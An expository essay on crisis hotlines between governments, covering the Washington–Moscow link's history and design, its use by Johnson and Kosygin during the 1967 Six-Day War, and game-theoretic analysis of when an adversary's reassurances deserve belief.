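# Leader hotlines and direct communication as checks on false beliefs about an adversary

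## What is a leader hotline, and what must go right for it to correct a false belief?

A hotline is a standing, dedicated link between two governments or militaries, kept ready for use in a crisis. The best-known one, officially called the Direct Communications Link, has joined Washington and Moscow since 1963. It was never the red telephone shown in films. India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and China and several of its neighbors have since set up their own lines. All have roughly the same purpose, which is to let somebody with authority ask or explain when one side may be wrong about what the other is doing, before anyone acts on the mistake.

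The Cuban missile crisis led to the creation of the Washington–Moscow line. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. For thirteen days the two countries were closer to nuclear war than at any other point in the Cold War. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted a settlement, but they had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels. Khrushchev's first offer was about 3,000 words long, and Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it, according to *From the Hotline to the first video call* (2021), a technical history on the website Electrospaces. By the time the White House had a reply ready, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines*, the two letters contradicted each other, and Kennedy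 and his advisers made decisions by speculating about what Moscow intended. Short of time, both leaders ended up communicating through the news media.

The delay wasted time and could also make a letter misleading, because after twelve hours in a crisis its author might no longer want what he wanted when he wrote it.

### From a magazine letter to a treaty

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the hotline proposal to 1958, before the crisis. That year, the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, put the idea to people in the US government. In 1960 Gorkin printed an open letter to President Eisenhower and Khrushchev that ended: "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" The same year he raised the idea with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate,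 and found both interested. The military and the State Department's diplomats reportedly objected because they did not want a president talking to the Russians behind their backs.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but Kennedy did not bring it up. The Berlin crisis that summer revived the idea. Washington made a formal proposal in April 1962 and Moscow submitted a draft treaty at the Geneva disarmament conference in June, but the talks then stalled.

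The United States and the Soviet Union moved quickly to set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. Miller quotes its warning that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response." The Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. Washington's first test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the Latin alphabet. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over the city.

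The short *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserves the link for emergencies and makes each government responsible for keeping its own end running and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. It does not require anyone to reply. Taylor and Bean (2022) add in *Close Calls* that it does not require either side to use the line and sets no rigid protocol for doing so. They think these gaps were probably a compromise, because having and using a hotline might have made a government's deterrent threats look weaker.

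### Why text, and why two languages

Rusk had wanted a telephone, but the negotiators settled on teletype, in which an operator types a message at one end and a machine prints it at the other. The reason, according to Simon and Simon, was that a telephone call could raise the risk of war through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, awkward phrasing and mistranslation. A caller expects an immediate answer, even a bad one. A printed message lets the recipient consult advisers and think about the consequences of a reply.

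Text was also easier to protect than speech. In the early 1960s hardly any voice encryption was strong enough for conversations at this level, and the better methods of the 1970s were national secrets that neither side would share with the other. An eavesdropper could have tapped the telex cable but could not have read the messages, so the historian Bernd Greiner overstated the case when he told DW, the German broadcaster, that the line, unlike a telephone, could not be tapped. The cipher machine combined each bit of the message, *m*, with a bit *k* from a tape of random bits, and transmitted *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The receiving machine combined *c* with the same *k* from an identical tape, which restored the message because (*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *k* = *m*. Operators destroyed each tape after use. This cipher is unbreakable if the tapes are truly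 random and nobody reuses or copies them.

The machines, which cost about $1,000 each, were a commercial Norwegian model, so neither government had to reveal its own cryptography. Each country made the tapes for its outgoing messages and had its embassy in the other capital deliver them. The tapes also gave the recipient some assurance about the sender, since someone without the tape could not simply compose a message that would decode into sensible text. But a matching tape indicated only which terminal the message came from, not who had written it.

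Moscow writes in Russian, Washington writes in English, and the recipient translates. To make this possible, the two governments exchanged teleprinters, four sets with Cyrillic type for the Pentagon and four with Latin type for Moscow. The purpose was to preserve the nuances of each language, but having the original also lets the recipient's translators go back to a doubtful word. If Moscow sent only its own English translation, the White House would read a Russian translator's mistake as the Soviet position, and nobody in Washington could check it against the Russian text.

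The hotline's main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut it by accident, and a Finnish farmer plowed it up. A radio circuit through Tangier served as backup. Operators test the link every hour, Washington on even hours and Moscow on odd ones, by sending poems, short stories and other nonpolitical texts, so they should notice a dead circuit within an hour or two.

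### Later changes and present condition

The link has changed its technology several times, and a voice line has joined it.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Teletype by cable, with radio as backup |
| 1978 | Two satellite circuits, agreed in 1971, take over from the cable, which becomes the backup |
| 1985–1988 | Fax, agreed in 1984, runs beside the teletype and then replaces it; leaders can now send maps, photographs and handwriting |
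| 1990 | The two governments agree on a separate secure telephone line between their presidents |
| 2008 | Email carries the messages; a new agreement covers text and voice in one secure system |
| 2021 | Presidents Biden and Putin hold the first video call over a secure line between the two countries |

At the teletype's 66 words a minute, Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter would have taken about 45 minutes to send. Email arrives almost instantly. Simon and Simon see a drawback in this speed, because a message sent before ordinary diplomats can do their work lacks the information they would have gathered. The telephone line did not replace text. Officials usually schedule presidential calls in advance so that interpreters can be present, and presidents also use the calls for routine business.

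Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the link works today, because most of the public evidence is remarks by Russian officials. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was asked whether the 1963 hotline was still active. In the version from the Russian news agency TASS, published in The Star as *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024), he said no and explained that the two presidents now had a special protected channel with video, though there had been no recent contact over it. In the Reuters version, which ran in the Deccan Herald, the "no" refers to the newer channel. The difference matters less than it seems, because the 2008 agreement had already formally ended the 1963 memorandum. The more important news was the lack of recent contact over the newer channel. The Kremlin's website listed no call between the two presidents since 12 February 2022.

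Contact has increased since then, even as arms control has declined. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The same day, the Pentagon announced that the two countries had restored a high-level military dialogue, dormant since 2021 (The Washington Times, 2026). That channel connects senior officers and is separate from the presidents' link. Ryan (2026), who took part in many such exchanges during thirty years in the US Army, expected it to help less than people hoped but still thought it better than not talking.

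In June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the hotlines between Russia and the United States still worked and that Moscow would keep the agreements on notifying each other of missile launches and large exercises, according to Куницына's report for the state broadcaster Vesti, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*. In October, Peskov said that Putin and Trump constantly assured each other that they were ready to talk at any moment; they had last spoken by telephone on 9 October, according to Российская газета's *Песков* (2026). Another deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said that month that Russia and NATO also have an emergency channel, which is used when needed, Lenta.ru reported in *В МИД России раскрыли подробности о канале экстренной связи с НАТО* (2026).

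The presidents do talk, but a scheduled call in a calm week is weak evidence about how an urgent written message would fare in a crisis. In *Lost Signals*, a November report from the Institute for Security and Technology, Murphy (2026) treats it as an open question whether leaders can still trust these lines when they need them most.

### What a hotline is worth

Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Miller thinks a hotline is worth having as insurance because it is simple and fairly cheap to set up and, though often unnecessary, could be decisive when a war nobody wants is about to start. But he acknowledges that leaders can ignore the line or use it to threaten. Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he sent Moscow a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure," and Jimmy Carter claimed to have used the line for the toughest message of his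 presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller also notes that a dishonest government could send lies over a hotline as easily as the truth. And the equipment might not survive the early stages of a nuclear war, when leaders would need it to stop the fighting.

*The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a more skeptical paper from the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued hotlines more for their prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. Taylor and Bean complain that everyone says hotlines enable "communication," but strategists and engineers mean different things by the word, and that this ambiguity may distort how the lines develop.

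The first two positions are compatible, since a government can want a hotline for show and still find it useful in a crisis. The comparison with insurance is flawed, however, because a hotline can add to the danger by delivering a threat or a lie faster than any embassy could. There is also little evidence to settle the matter. Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which Moscow or Washington used the line during the Cold War, but only the messages from June 1967, the first war among those episodes, are readily available to researchers.

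Taylor and Bean's complaint is the most useful one here, because "communication" hides several separate things that can each go wrong.

### Six steps from a message to a corrected belief

The designers of the 1963 hotline had honest mistakes in mind, such as an accident or a misread maneuver. A harder case is manipulated threat perception, which is a false belief about an adversary's actions or intentions that a third party, an insider or a machine has planted or reinforced. Unlike with an honest mistake, somebody may be working to sustain the belief and may have prepared the victim to dismiss the adversary's denial. In May 1967, for instance, the Soviet leadership gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent forces into the Sinai within days, and by June the region was at war. Historians still argue about what Moscow wanted.

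In an invented example, a third country wants Northland and Southland to fight. It slips Northland's spies a forged order for Southland's fleet to sail at dawn and seize an island. The fleet is about to sail, but for an exercise. Northland puts its bombers on alert. Southland's president, who doesn't know about the forgery, sees the bombers, guesses at the reason and writes over the hotline: "Our ships leave at dawn for an exercise. They will stay south of the strait." Six things must go right for this message to correct Northland's false belief.

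1. Somebody answers the line. It is three in the morning in Northland, and an operator has to be at the terminal, with permission to take the message and wake the president.
2. Northland authenticates the sender. The message has to come from Southland's president, and Northland has to be able to tell. An impostor could have written it, or an officer with no authority to promise anything.
3. The words arrive intact. If a fault cuts off the second sentence, what remains confirms the most alarming detail in the forgery: the ships leave at dawn.
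4. Northland understands the words. Suppose that Southland's word for "exercise" can also mean "operation," and that a tired translator picks the wrong one.
5. The president believes them. A Southland that did mean to take the island would also call the voyage an exercise, and a clever forger will have written that cover story into the fake order. The promise about the strait is worth more, since Northland can follow the ships on radar.
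6. The president acts on them. Belief is no use if the bombers have already left and nobody recalls them, or if the president is convinced but gives way to generals who are not.

The whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, the sequence would succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). These figures are invented, and real failures are not independent. For example, a president who already distrusts Southland may leave the line unanswered and also disbelieve any message that gets through. A manipulator needs to break only one step and can choose the easiest. Later sections examine where each step fails, first in real crises and then when machines translate, summarize or imitate the messages.

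## What happened when leaders first used the hotline in a war?

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a war in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan for six days. The crisis grew out of the false report about Israeli troops on the Syrian border, which the Politburo, the Soviet Union's governing committee, passed to Egypt on 12 May. According to Simon and Simon, the Politburo expected Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to "take the necessary steps." According to a CIA memorandum of 9 June, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the Soviets said Israel would move against Syria between 17 and 21 May. The CIA thought Moscow had also advised the Arabs to stay calm, but that its warnings about Israel inflamed them anyway.

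Several people tried to disprove the report. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, invited the Soviet ambassador to tour the border to look for the troops, but the ambassador declined. Egypt's own chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Damascus on 14 May and found no sign of a build-up. On 19 May the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, told the Security Council that UN observers had seen no troop concentrations on either side of the line. Nasser still expelled the UN peacekeepers from the Sinai and moved his army in. On 23 May he closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's shipping route to the Red Sea. Israel considered the closure an act of war.

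So Cairo had a refutation from its own general two days after the warning. Perhaps Nasser did not believe Fawzi, or perhaps he no longer cared whether the report was true, because backing down would have humiliated him. Either way, the correction reached Egypt but did not change what Nasser did. The Washington–Moscow line could not have fixed this directly, since neither Egypt nor Israel was on it, but Moscow could have withdrawn the report.

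Scholars still disagree about whether Moscow knew the report was false. *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* (Ro'i and Morozov 2008) argues that the Soviets did not intend a war. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue in *Foxbats over Dimona* that the Soviets provoked it deliberately. Simon and Simon decline to choose because Soviet behavior was contradictory and decisive documents may not exist.

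### Three weeks of silence

The hotline carried no crisis message until 5 June. Before then the two governments talked through ordinary channels, though not very usefully. On 24 May Boris Sedov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that the Soviet Union would intervene if the United States took military action. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, appealed to the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, to prevent a war, in a letter that opens their exchange, *The Six-Day War*. On 27 May Kosygin warned President Lyndon Johnson that Soviet restraint would end if the Arab states' interests suffered. The next day Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, each asked Moscow to act alongside Washington, and neither got an answer.

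Simon and Simon criticize Moscow for not using the hotline, arguing that a government working for peace should have used every available channel, at least after 28 May. But Washington did not use the hotline in those weeks either.

Once the war started, the hotline carried 20 messages in six days. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 19 of them, and the other was a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, which the White House repeated over the line. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Kosygin's opening message was the first substantive one since the link went into service in 1963. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line* lists nine messages from Moscow and eleven from Washington. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English, and none ran over 500 words. The Soviet messages were shorter partly because Russian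 has no articles, but Simon and Simon also attribute the difference to Johnson being talkative and Kosygin's messages probably coming out of Politburo meetings.

Early press accounts were less exact. In July 1968 *Reader's Digest* reported that the two sides had used the line five times and that Moscow had indicated it would risk nuclear war, according to JTA's *‘Reader’s Digest’ Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968). Messages passed on five days, which may explain the figure. The closest the messages came to a nuclear threat was Kosygin's phrase about "a grave catastrophe" on the last day.

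### Was the first message a decoy?

At 7:57 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, about six hours after Israel's first air strikes, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara telephoned Johnson. "The Moscow hot line is operating," he said, "and allegedly Kosygin is at the other end." Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington that week. He recalled a year later, in Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, that the Soviets had asked more than once whether Johnson was in the room with the machine.

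McNamara read out an early translation of Kosygin's message, which said the great powers had a responsibility to "attempt to end" the fighting. The official translation used stronger language, giving them a duty to "secure the immediate cessation" of it, but it was not ready until 10:08. Johnson had already replied at 8:57 with *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, in which he welcomed the approach and promised to use American influence for a ceasefire.

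The Americans also made a mistake that morning. Their operators asked the operators in Moscow how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin," and used that in a message from President Johnson. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end and later told Thompson that he had been startled. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them, although Dobrynin guessed what had happened.

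Kosygin's message was short and bland. Besides mentioning the duty of the great powers, he gave an assurance that the Soviet Union was working for peace and expressed hope that the United States would use its influence on Israel. Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo prepared the text before the war as a diversion to gain time for the Arab armies. Nothing in it was too urgent for ordinary diplomatic channels. Kosygin mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. He showed no alarm, although the Soviet embassy in Cairo had learned about half an hour into the war that Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force.

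Other circumstantial evidence includes Kosygin's remark, when he inspected the hotline machine before the war, that Moscow might need it soon. Soviet intelligence also had details of when Israel was likely to attack. Soviet officials often drafted statements days ahead, and on 5 June the state media broadcast war reports written before the fighting began.

The case for early drafting is fairly good, but the inference from early drafting to deception is much weaker. A government that expects a war can write a sincere appeal for peace in advance. Simon and Simon concede in a note that Moscow may not have known how far the fighting had spread, in which case the odd omissions were due to ignorance rather than deception.

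The message left a good impression in Washington. Later that morning Eugene Rostow, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told an Israeli diplomat that Washington had had "urgent and quite constructive exchanges" with the Soviets, according to a telegram reprinted by Jewish Virtual Library. Four days later the CIA wrote that Moscow had made contact quickly to reassure Johnson that it planned no confrontation. The CIA may have read an honest message correctly, or the message may have been a decoy that worked. The text does not show which, because Moscow gave up nothing by sending it and made no commitments in it.

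### "You know where our carriers are"

On 6 June Cairo alleged that planes from American aircraft carriers had joined the attacks on Egypt. The story may have started as an honest mistake. The day before, King Hussein of Jordan had told foreign ambassadors that his radar had tracked 16 unidentified aircraft flying into Israel from two carriers off Tel Aviv. The US Navy answered that none of its carriers in the region had come within 400 miles of Israel, and the State Department suggested that the Jordanians had seen Israeli bombers returning. But when Cairo made the charge, Johnson considered it an invention. Mobs attacked American embassies, and Johnson told Kosygin on 7 June that seven Arab countries had broken off relations with the United States.

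Johnson had first raised the matter over the hotline on 6 June. He wrote that, "since you know where our carriers are," he hoped Kosygin could "put Cairo right." Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word, because Soviet ships had shadowed the carriers constantly since 2 June and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel.

The Soviet government asked its ships' crews in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They said no, and the Soviet press stopped repeating the charge. American diplomats in Moscow had earlier complained about the coverage, but a deputy foreign minister told them only that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was official policy. The same complaint got more attention over the hotline, perhaps because it was sent in the president's name.

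Kosygin apparently had no false belief to correct. Simon and Simon find that he never believed Nasser's story, based partly on a letter that Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, sent the president on 8 June. The inquiry may have settled doubts among other Soviet officials, or given them a respectable reason to drop a story they already distrusted. The clear change is in what Soviet newspapers printed.

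Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported. Simon and Simon think he should have, because his silence left Washington guessing what Moscow believed, though it preserved a small bargaining advantage for him. By 10 June Johnson claimed to know what Moscow believed. He wrote that Kosygin knew the charge was "a total lie" and asked him to say so in public, but Kosygin's next message did not mention it. Nasser had repeated the accusation the day before, and the people who most needed correcting, in Cairo and the other Arab capitals, had heard nothing from Moscow to contradict him.

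The bargaining on 6 June over a ceasefire went badly. At 5:34 that morning Kosygin demanded an immediate ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines, terms the Politburo had settled about ten hours earlier. In his reply, Johnson backed an American draft resolution that also included withdrawal, but insisted on free passage through the Straits of Tiran. By the time Moscow received his reply, the two countries' ambassadors to the UN, Arthur Goldberg and Nikolai Fedorenko, were already meeting in New York. Soviet diplomatic cables were so slow that a deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say new instructions were coming.

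Fedorenko then accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal. Thompson told Davis that the Americans in the White House Situation Room were elated and surprised, because Washington would probably have agreed to include withdrawal. Thompson said that Kosygin by then "wanted to get away from" the resolution. Simon and Simon report instead that Gromyko's instructions allowed a simple ceasefire as a fallback, and that Kosygin used the hotline that evening to tell Johnson, who already knew, that Moscow had accepted it. In both accounts the Soviets gave up a term they might have won, and the hotline did not help because their link to their own ambassador was slow.

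### The planes that went to the *Liberty*

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet, the US Navy's force in the Mediterranean, sent armed planes from its carriers toward the scene. Cairo had made its accusation two days earlier, and a Soviet observer could easily have taken the planes as proof of it.

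At 10:15 a.m. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to explain the flight. At 11:17 Johnson repeated the explanation over the hotline, in the only exchange that he began. He wrote that planes from the carrier *Saratoga* were going to investigate and that this was the flight's "sole purpose," and he asked Kosygin to inform the "proper parties." Moscow had the message by 11:24. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from it, although his embassy had known for an hour. At 12:20 Kosygin replied that he had passed the information to Nasser.

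Thompson thought this was the right way to use the line and told Davis that it had made "a big impression on the Russians." The message is the war's best example of preventing a false belief, although nobody can know whether Moscow would have misread the planes without it. Kosygin referred to a "Liberty Type Ship," apparently mistaking the vessel's name for the class of wartime cargo ships, and Kohler telephoned the embassy to correct him. The one misunderstanding did no harm because the message was about the planes.

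Johnson's assurance was also incomplete. He called the *Liberty* "an auxiliary ship" and did not mention its intelligence work. More seriously, the fleet's commander had authorized his pilots at 9:39 to use force, "including destruction," to protect the ship. The timestamps on his telegrams indicate that he had ordered them back by 10:40. So when Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were on their way to investigate, they had gone out ready to fight and already had orders to return. Soviet ships could track the planes but could not read their instructions. If the pilots had reached the *Liberty* and sunk an Israeli boat, Kosygin would have had good reason to doubt Johnson's next message.

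### "Including military"

Neither leader used the hotline on 9 June, the day Israel began its ground attack on Syria, Moscow's most valued ally in the region. The next morning the Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel. About two hours later, at 8:48, Kosygin sent the sharpest message of the war. If the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours," he wrote, Moscow would "adopt an independent decision," which might bring the two powers into a clash and lead to "a grave catastrophe." He proposed that Johnson demand an unconditional halt from Israel. He said Moscow would warn Israel that it would take necessary actions, "including military," if Israel did not stop, and he ended by asking for Johnson's views.

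The Russian text reached the American terminal at 8:52. By 9:00 a translator had made a sight translation, done while reading and without revision, and Johnson had it at 9:05. Thompson then checked the Russian and confirmed that it contained the word "military", which he could do only because Moscow had sent the message in the original Russian. In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered the same check.

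The source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* allow a comparison with earlier days. All times are Washington time.

| Kosygin's message | Sent | Sight translation | Reaches Johnson | Rough translation | Final translation | Johnson's answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 7:47 | 8:05 | 8:15 | 8:30 | 10:08 | 8:57 |
| 7 June | 8:18 | 8:29 | 8:34 | 8:36 | 9:20 | 11:18 |
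| 8 June, first | 9:48 | 10:28 | 10:31 | 10:34 | 12:35 | 12:01 |
| 10 June, first | 8:48 | 9:00 | 9:05 | none noted | none noted | 9:39 |
| 10 June, second | 9:44 | 10:00 | 10:05 | none noted | none noted | 10:58 |

Johnson also replied before the final translation was ready on 5 and 8 June, but on those days he at least had a rough one. For 10 June, there is no note of anything beyond the sight translation. Staff may have made fuller versions without logging them. If they did not, Thompson's look at one phrase was the only second reading of the threat before Johnson replied. The closing request for Johnson's views also mattered because it kept the exchange open, and a short summary could easily have left it out.

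In the Situation Room, Johnson's advisers argued about whether the Soviets meant to send forces or were testing him. Some worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Thompson feared that Moscow suspected the United States of wanting to bring down the Syrian government. Johnson chose a calm reply with no threat, and at 9:39 he told Kosygin that Israel had promised a ceasefire and believed the firing had stopped.

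Kosygin's answer started five minutes later, leaving little time for the reflection that a text link was supposed to allow. He wrote that Johnson's information was "not borne out," that Moscow was in constant touch with Damascus, and that the Israelis were advancing on the city.

Both leaders were now passing on what their allies had told them, and neither could check it well. The United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, so Helms tried to reach friendly governments that did. At 10:00 Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach asked the Israeli ambassador whether the report that Washington had given Moscow was correct. "It had better be or our credibility with the Russians would suffer," Katzenbach said, according to the memorandum reprinted by Jewish Virtual Library. The ambassador denied any move on Damascus. When Kosygin wrote again at 11:31, having contacted the Syrians, he placed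 the fighting near Quneitra, some 40 miles from the capital. Johnson had reported too early that the shooting was over, and Kosygin was now describing a much smaller advance toward Damascus than he had before.

A television report eased the tension. While watching the Security Council's session, the Americans saw a report that Israel would accept whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's representative proposed. Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy included this in the 10:58 message to Kosygin. An hour later Johnson wrote that the fighting appeared to be ending.

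McNamara had meanwhile proposed turning the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson agreed to the move. Some historians say this silent signal made the Soviets back down, but Simon and Simon note that the orders went out too late to have had that effect. The telegram with the orders is timed 11:22, nine minutes before Kosygin's last and much milder message.

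The threat probably hastened an Israeli halt that was already under way. Hours before it, Israel's foreign minister had told the American ambassador that his country would not go on to Damascus and hoped for a ceasefire within hours. The night before, Rusk had pressed Israel to stop. Katzenbach did leave the Situation Room early to press harder, and Remez, writing for History News Network, thinks the threat deterred Israel from going further into Syria. It also led to a morning that Helms and Thompson both remembered as extremely grave. Simon and Simon call the threat reckless whether or not Moscow meant it, and credit the peaceful outcome mainly to the Americans' level heads.

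### Faster than the diplomats

On 10 June the KGB also instructed Sedov to ask Garthoff informally how the United States would respond to a Soviet intervention. By the time the two men had lunch in Washington, it was too late to matter, since the leaders had already exchanged all six of the day's messages in a little over three hours. If that exchange had gone badly, the Politburo would have had to decide without Garthoff's answer.

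Simon and Simon use the lunch as their main example of the drawback of the hotline's speed, and they add that this speed leaves allies no time to be heard about their own fate. They conclude that the line was much better for exchanging information, as with the *Liberty*, than for negotiating, for which leaders still needed a less prominent channel. The record supports them on both points, though the hotline did not cause all of the hurry on 10 June, because Kosygin himself chose a deadline of a few hours.

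Johnson and Kosygin met two weeks later at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Johnson praised Kosygin for opening the exchange and said it had eased the situation. Simon and Simon think that is only partly true. When Johnson suggested an annual summit, Kosygin declined, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Simon and Simon find this remark troubling, because a line that leaders use for everything no longer signals an emergency. But neither government used the hotline again for four years.

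## When should a leader believe an adversary's reassurance?

Nobody can tell from the text of Kosygin's opening message in June 1967 whether he meant it, and the same is true of most reassurances between adversaries. A government may say it is not about to attack because it wants peace and hopes to keep the other side calm, or because it is about to attack and wants the other side unprepared. In September 1938 Adolf Hitler declared that the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial claim in Europe. German troops entered Prague the following March. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), which discusses the false assurances of that crisis, argues that assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. If so, leaders need assurances most when being wrong about them would do the most harm.

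Game theorists call a reassurance cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice from the sender and commits the sender to nothing, so an honest or a dishonest sender could send it. A costly signal is an act or statement that a sender with hostile plans would have to sacrifice a lot to imitate. A checkable claim is one the receiver can test independently, such as a statement about where a fleet is.

### How far a denial should move a belief

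Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, puts a number on the problem. Suppose that Northland's president thinks there is a 60% chance that Southland is about to attack, and that Southland then sends a reassurance over the hotline. A peaceful Southland would send one 95% of the time (the other 5% allows for pride, confusion or a dead line). An attacker would send one 90% of the time. With *A* for attack and *m* for the message:

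P(*A* | *m*) = P(*m* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*m* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*m* | not *A*) P(not *A*)]

= (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.54 / 0.92 ≈ 0.59

The president's belief falls only from 60% to about 59%, because an attacker would be almost as likely to send the message as a peaceful neighbor. Ten independent denials would lower the belief to about 47%, but an attacker with a cover story will repeat it whenever asked, so later denials add almost nothing to the first.

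Now suppose Southland sends its landing ships back to port and unloads them in view of Northland's satellites, which an attacker could do only 10% of the time without disrupting its plans. The same formula gives 0.06 / 0.44, so the belief falls to about 14%.

The absence of an expected reassurance is also evidence. If the president expected an ordinary reassurance and none came, the president's estimate of the chance of an attack should rise from 60% to 75%. If the president expected the ships to turn back and they did not, it should rise to about 96%. The president could therefore misjudge a peaceful Southland that didn't know its ships were expected to turn back.

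### Why an adversary's words carry so little

The standard theory of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message that requires no sacrifice to send and that the receiver cannot verify. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender cannot credibly report exactly what it knows, only which of a few ranges the truth falls in.

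Suppose the danger from Southland lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and Northland considers every value equally likely. Northland wants its level of alert to match the danger, while Southland wants the alert to be 0.1 lower than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual alert and the one it wants. If Northland took precise reports at face value, Southland would understate the danger by 0.1, Northland would learn to correct for this, and the reports would stop being informative. But Southland can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.7. Northland responds to "below" with an alert of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 0.7, Southland would like an alert of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers the lower alert when the danger is below 0.7 and the higher one when it is above,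 so it has no reason to lie.

The dividing line moves up as the two sides' interests diverge. Once Southland wants an alert 0.25 lower than Northland does, the "below" range covers the whole scale and the message carries no information. The *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof of the theorem behind this pattern and gives a correct proof.

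Crawford and Sobel conclude that talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. This is hard to apply to a hotline because their model assumes that the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from its own, which is what a leader in a crisis is trying to find out. A peaceful Southland wants nearly what Northland wants, which is to avoid a war that starts by mistake, while a Southland that plans to attack wants Northland's alert at zero, whatever the truth. Both would send Northland the same reassurance.

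James Fearon reaches a similar result for states bargaining under threat of war. Since wars are expensive, two rational governments should prefer a settlement to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) attributes their failure to reach one partly to each side's private information about its own strength and resolve, which it has reasons to misrepresent. In Fearon's model, state A decides how much to seize from state B, and B either accepts the loss or fights. Before A decides, B can announce what it would fight for. If some announcement made A seize less, B would make it whether or not it was true. So A learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases where A picks demands at random), and the risk of war is the same as it would be without any talk.

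That model concerns governments that exaggerate their willingness to fight. Fearon points out that governments may also hide this willingness, to preserve the advantage of striking first or to avoid looking like the aggressor. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans against Serbia and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. According to Fearon, this may be why the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become much harder for anyone to back down.

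Fearon's remedy is a costly signal, and he lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be politically damaging to break. The first four mainly show that a government is ready to fight, so they are poor ways to reassure an adversary. Fearon also warns that costly signals can raise the risk of war. Mobilizing troops, for example, is convincing partly because it is dangerous.

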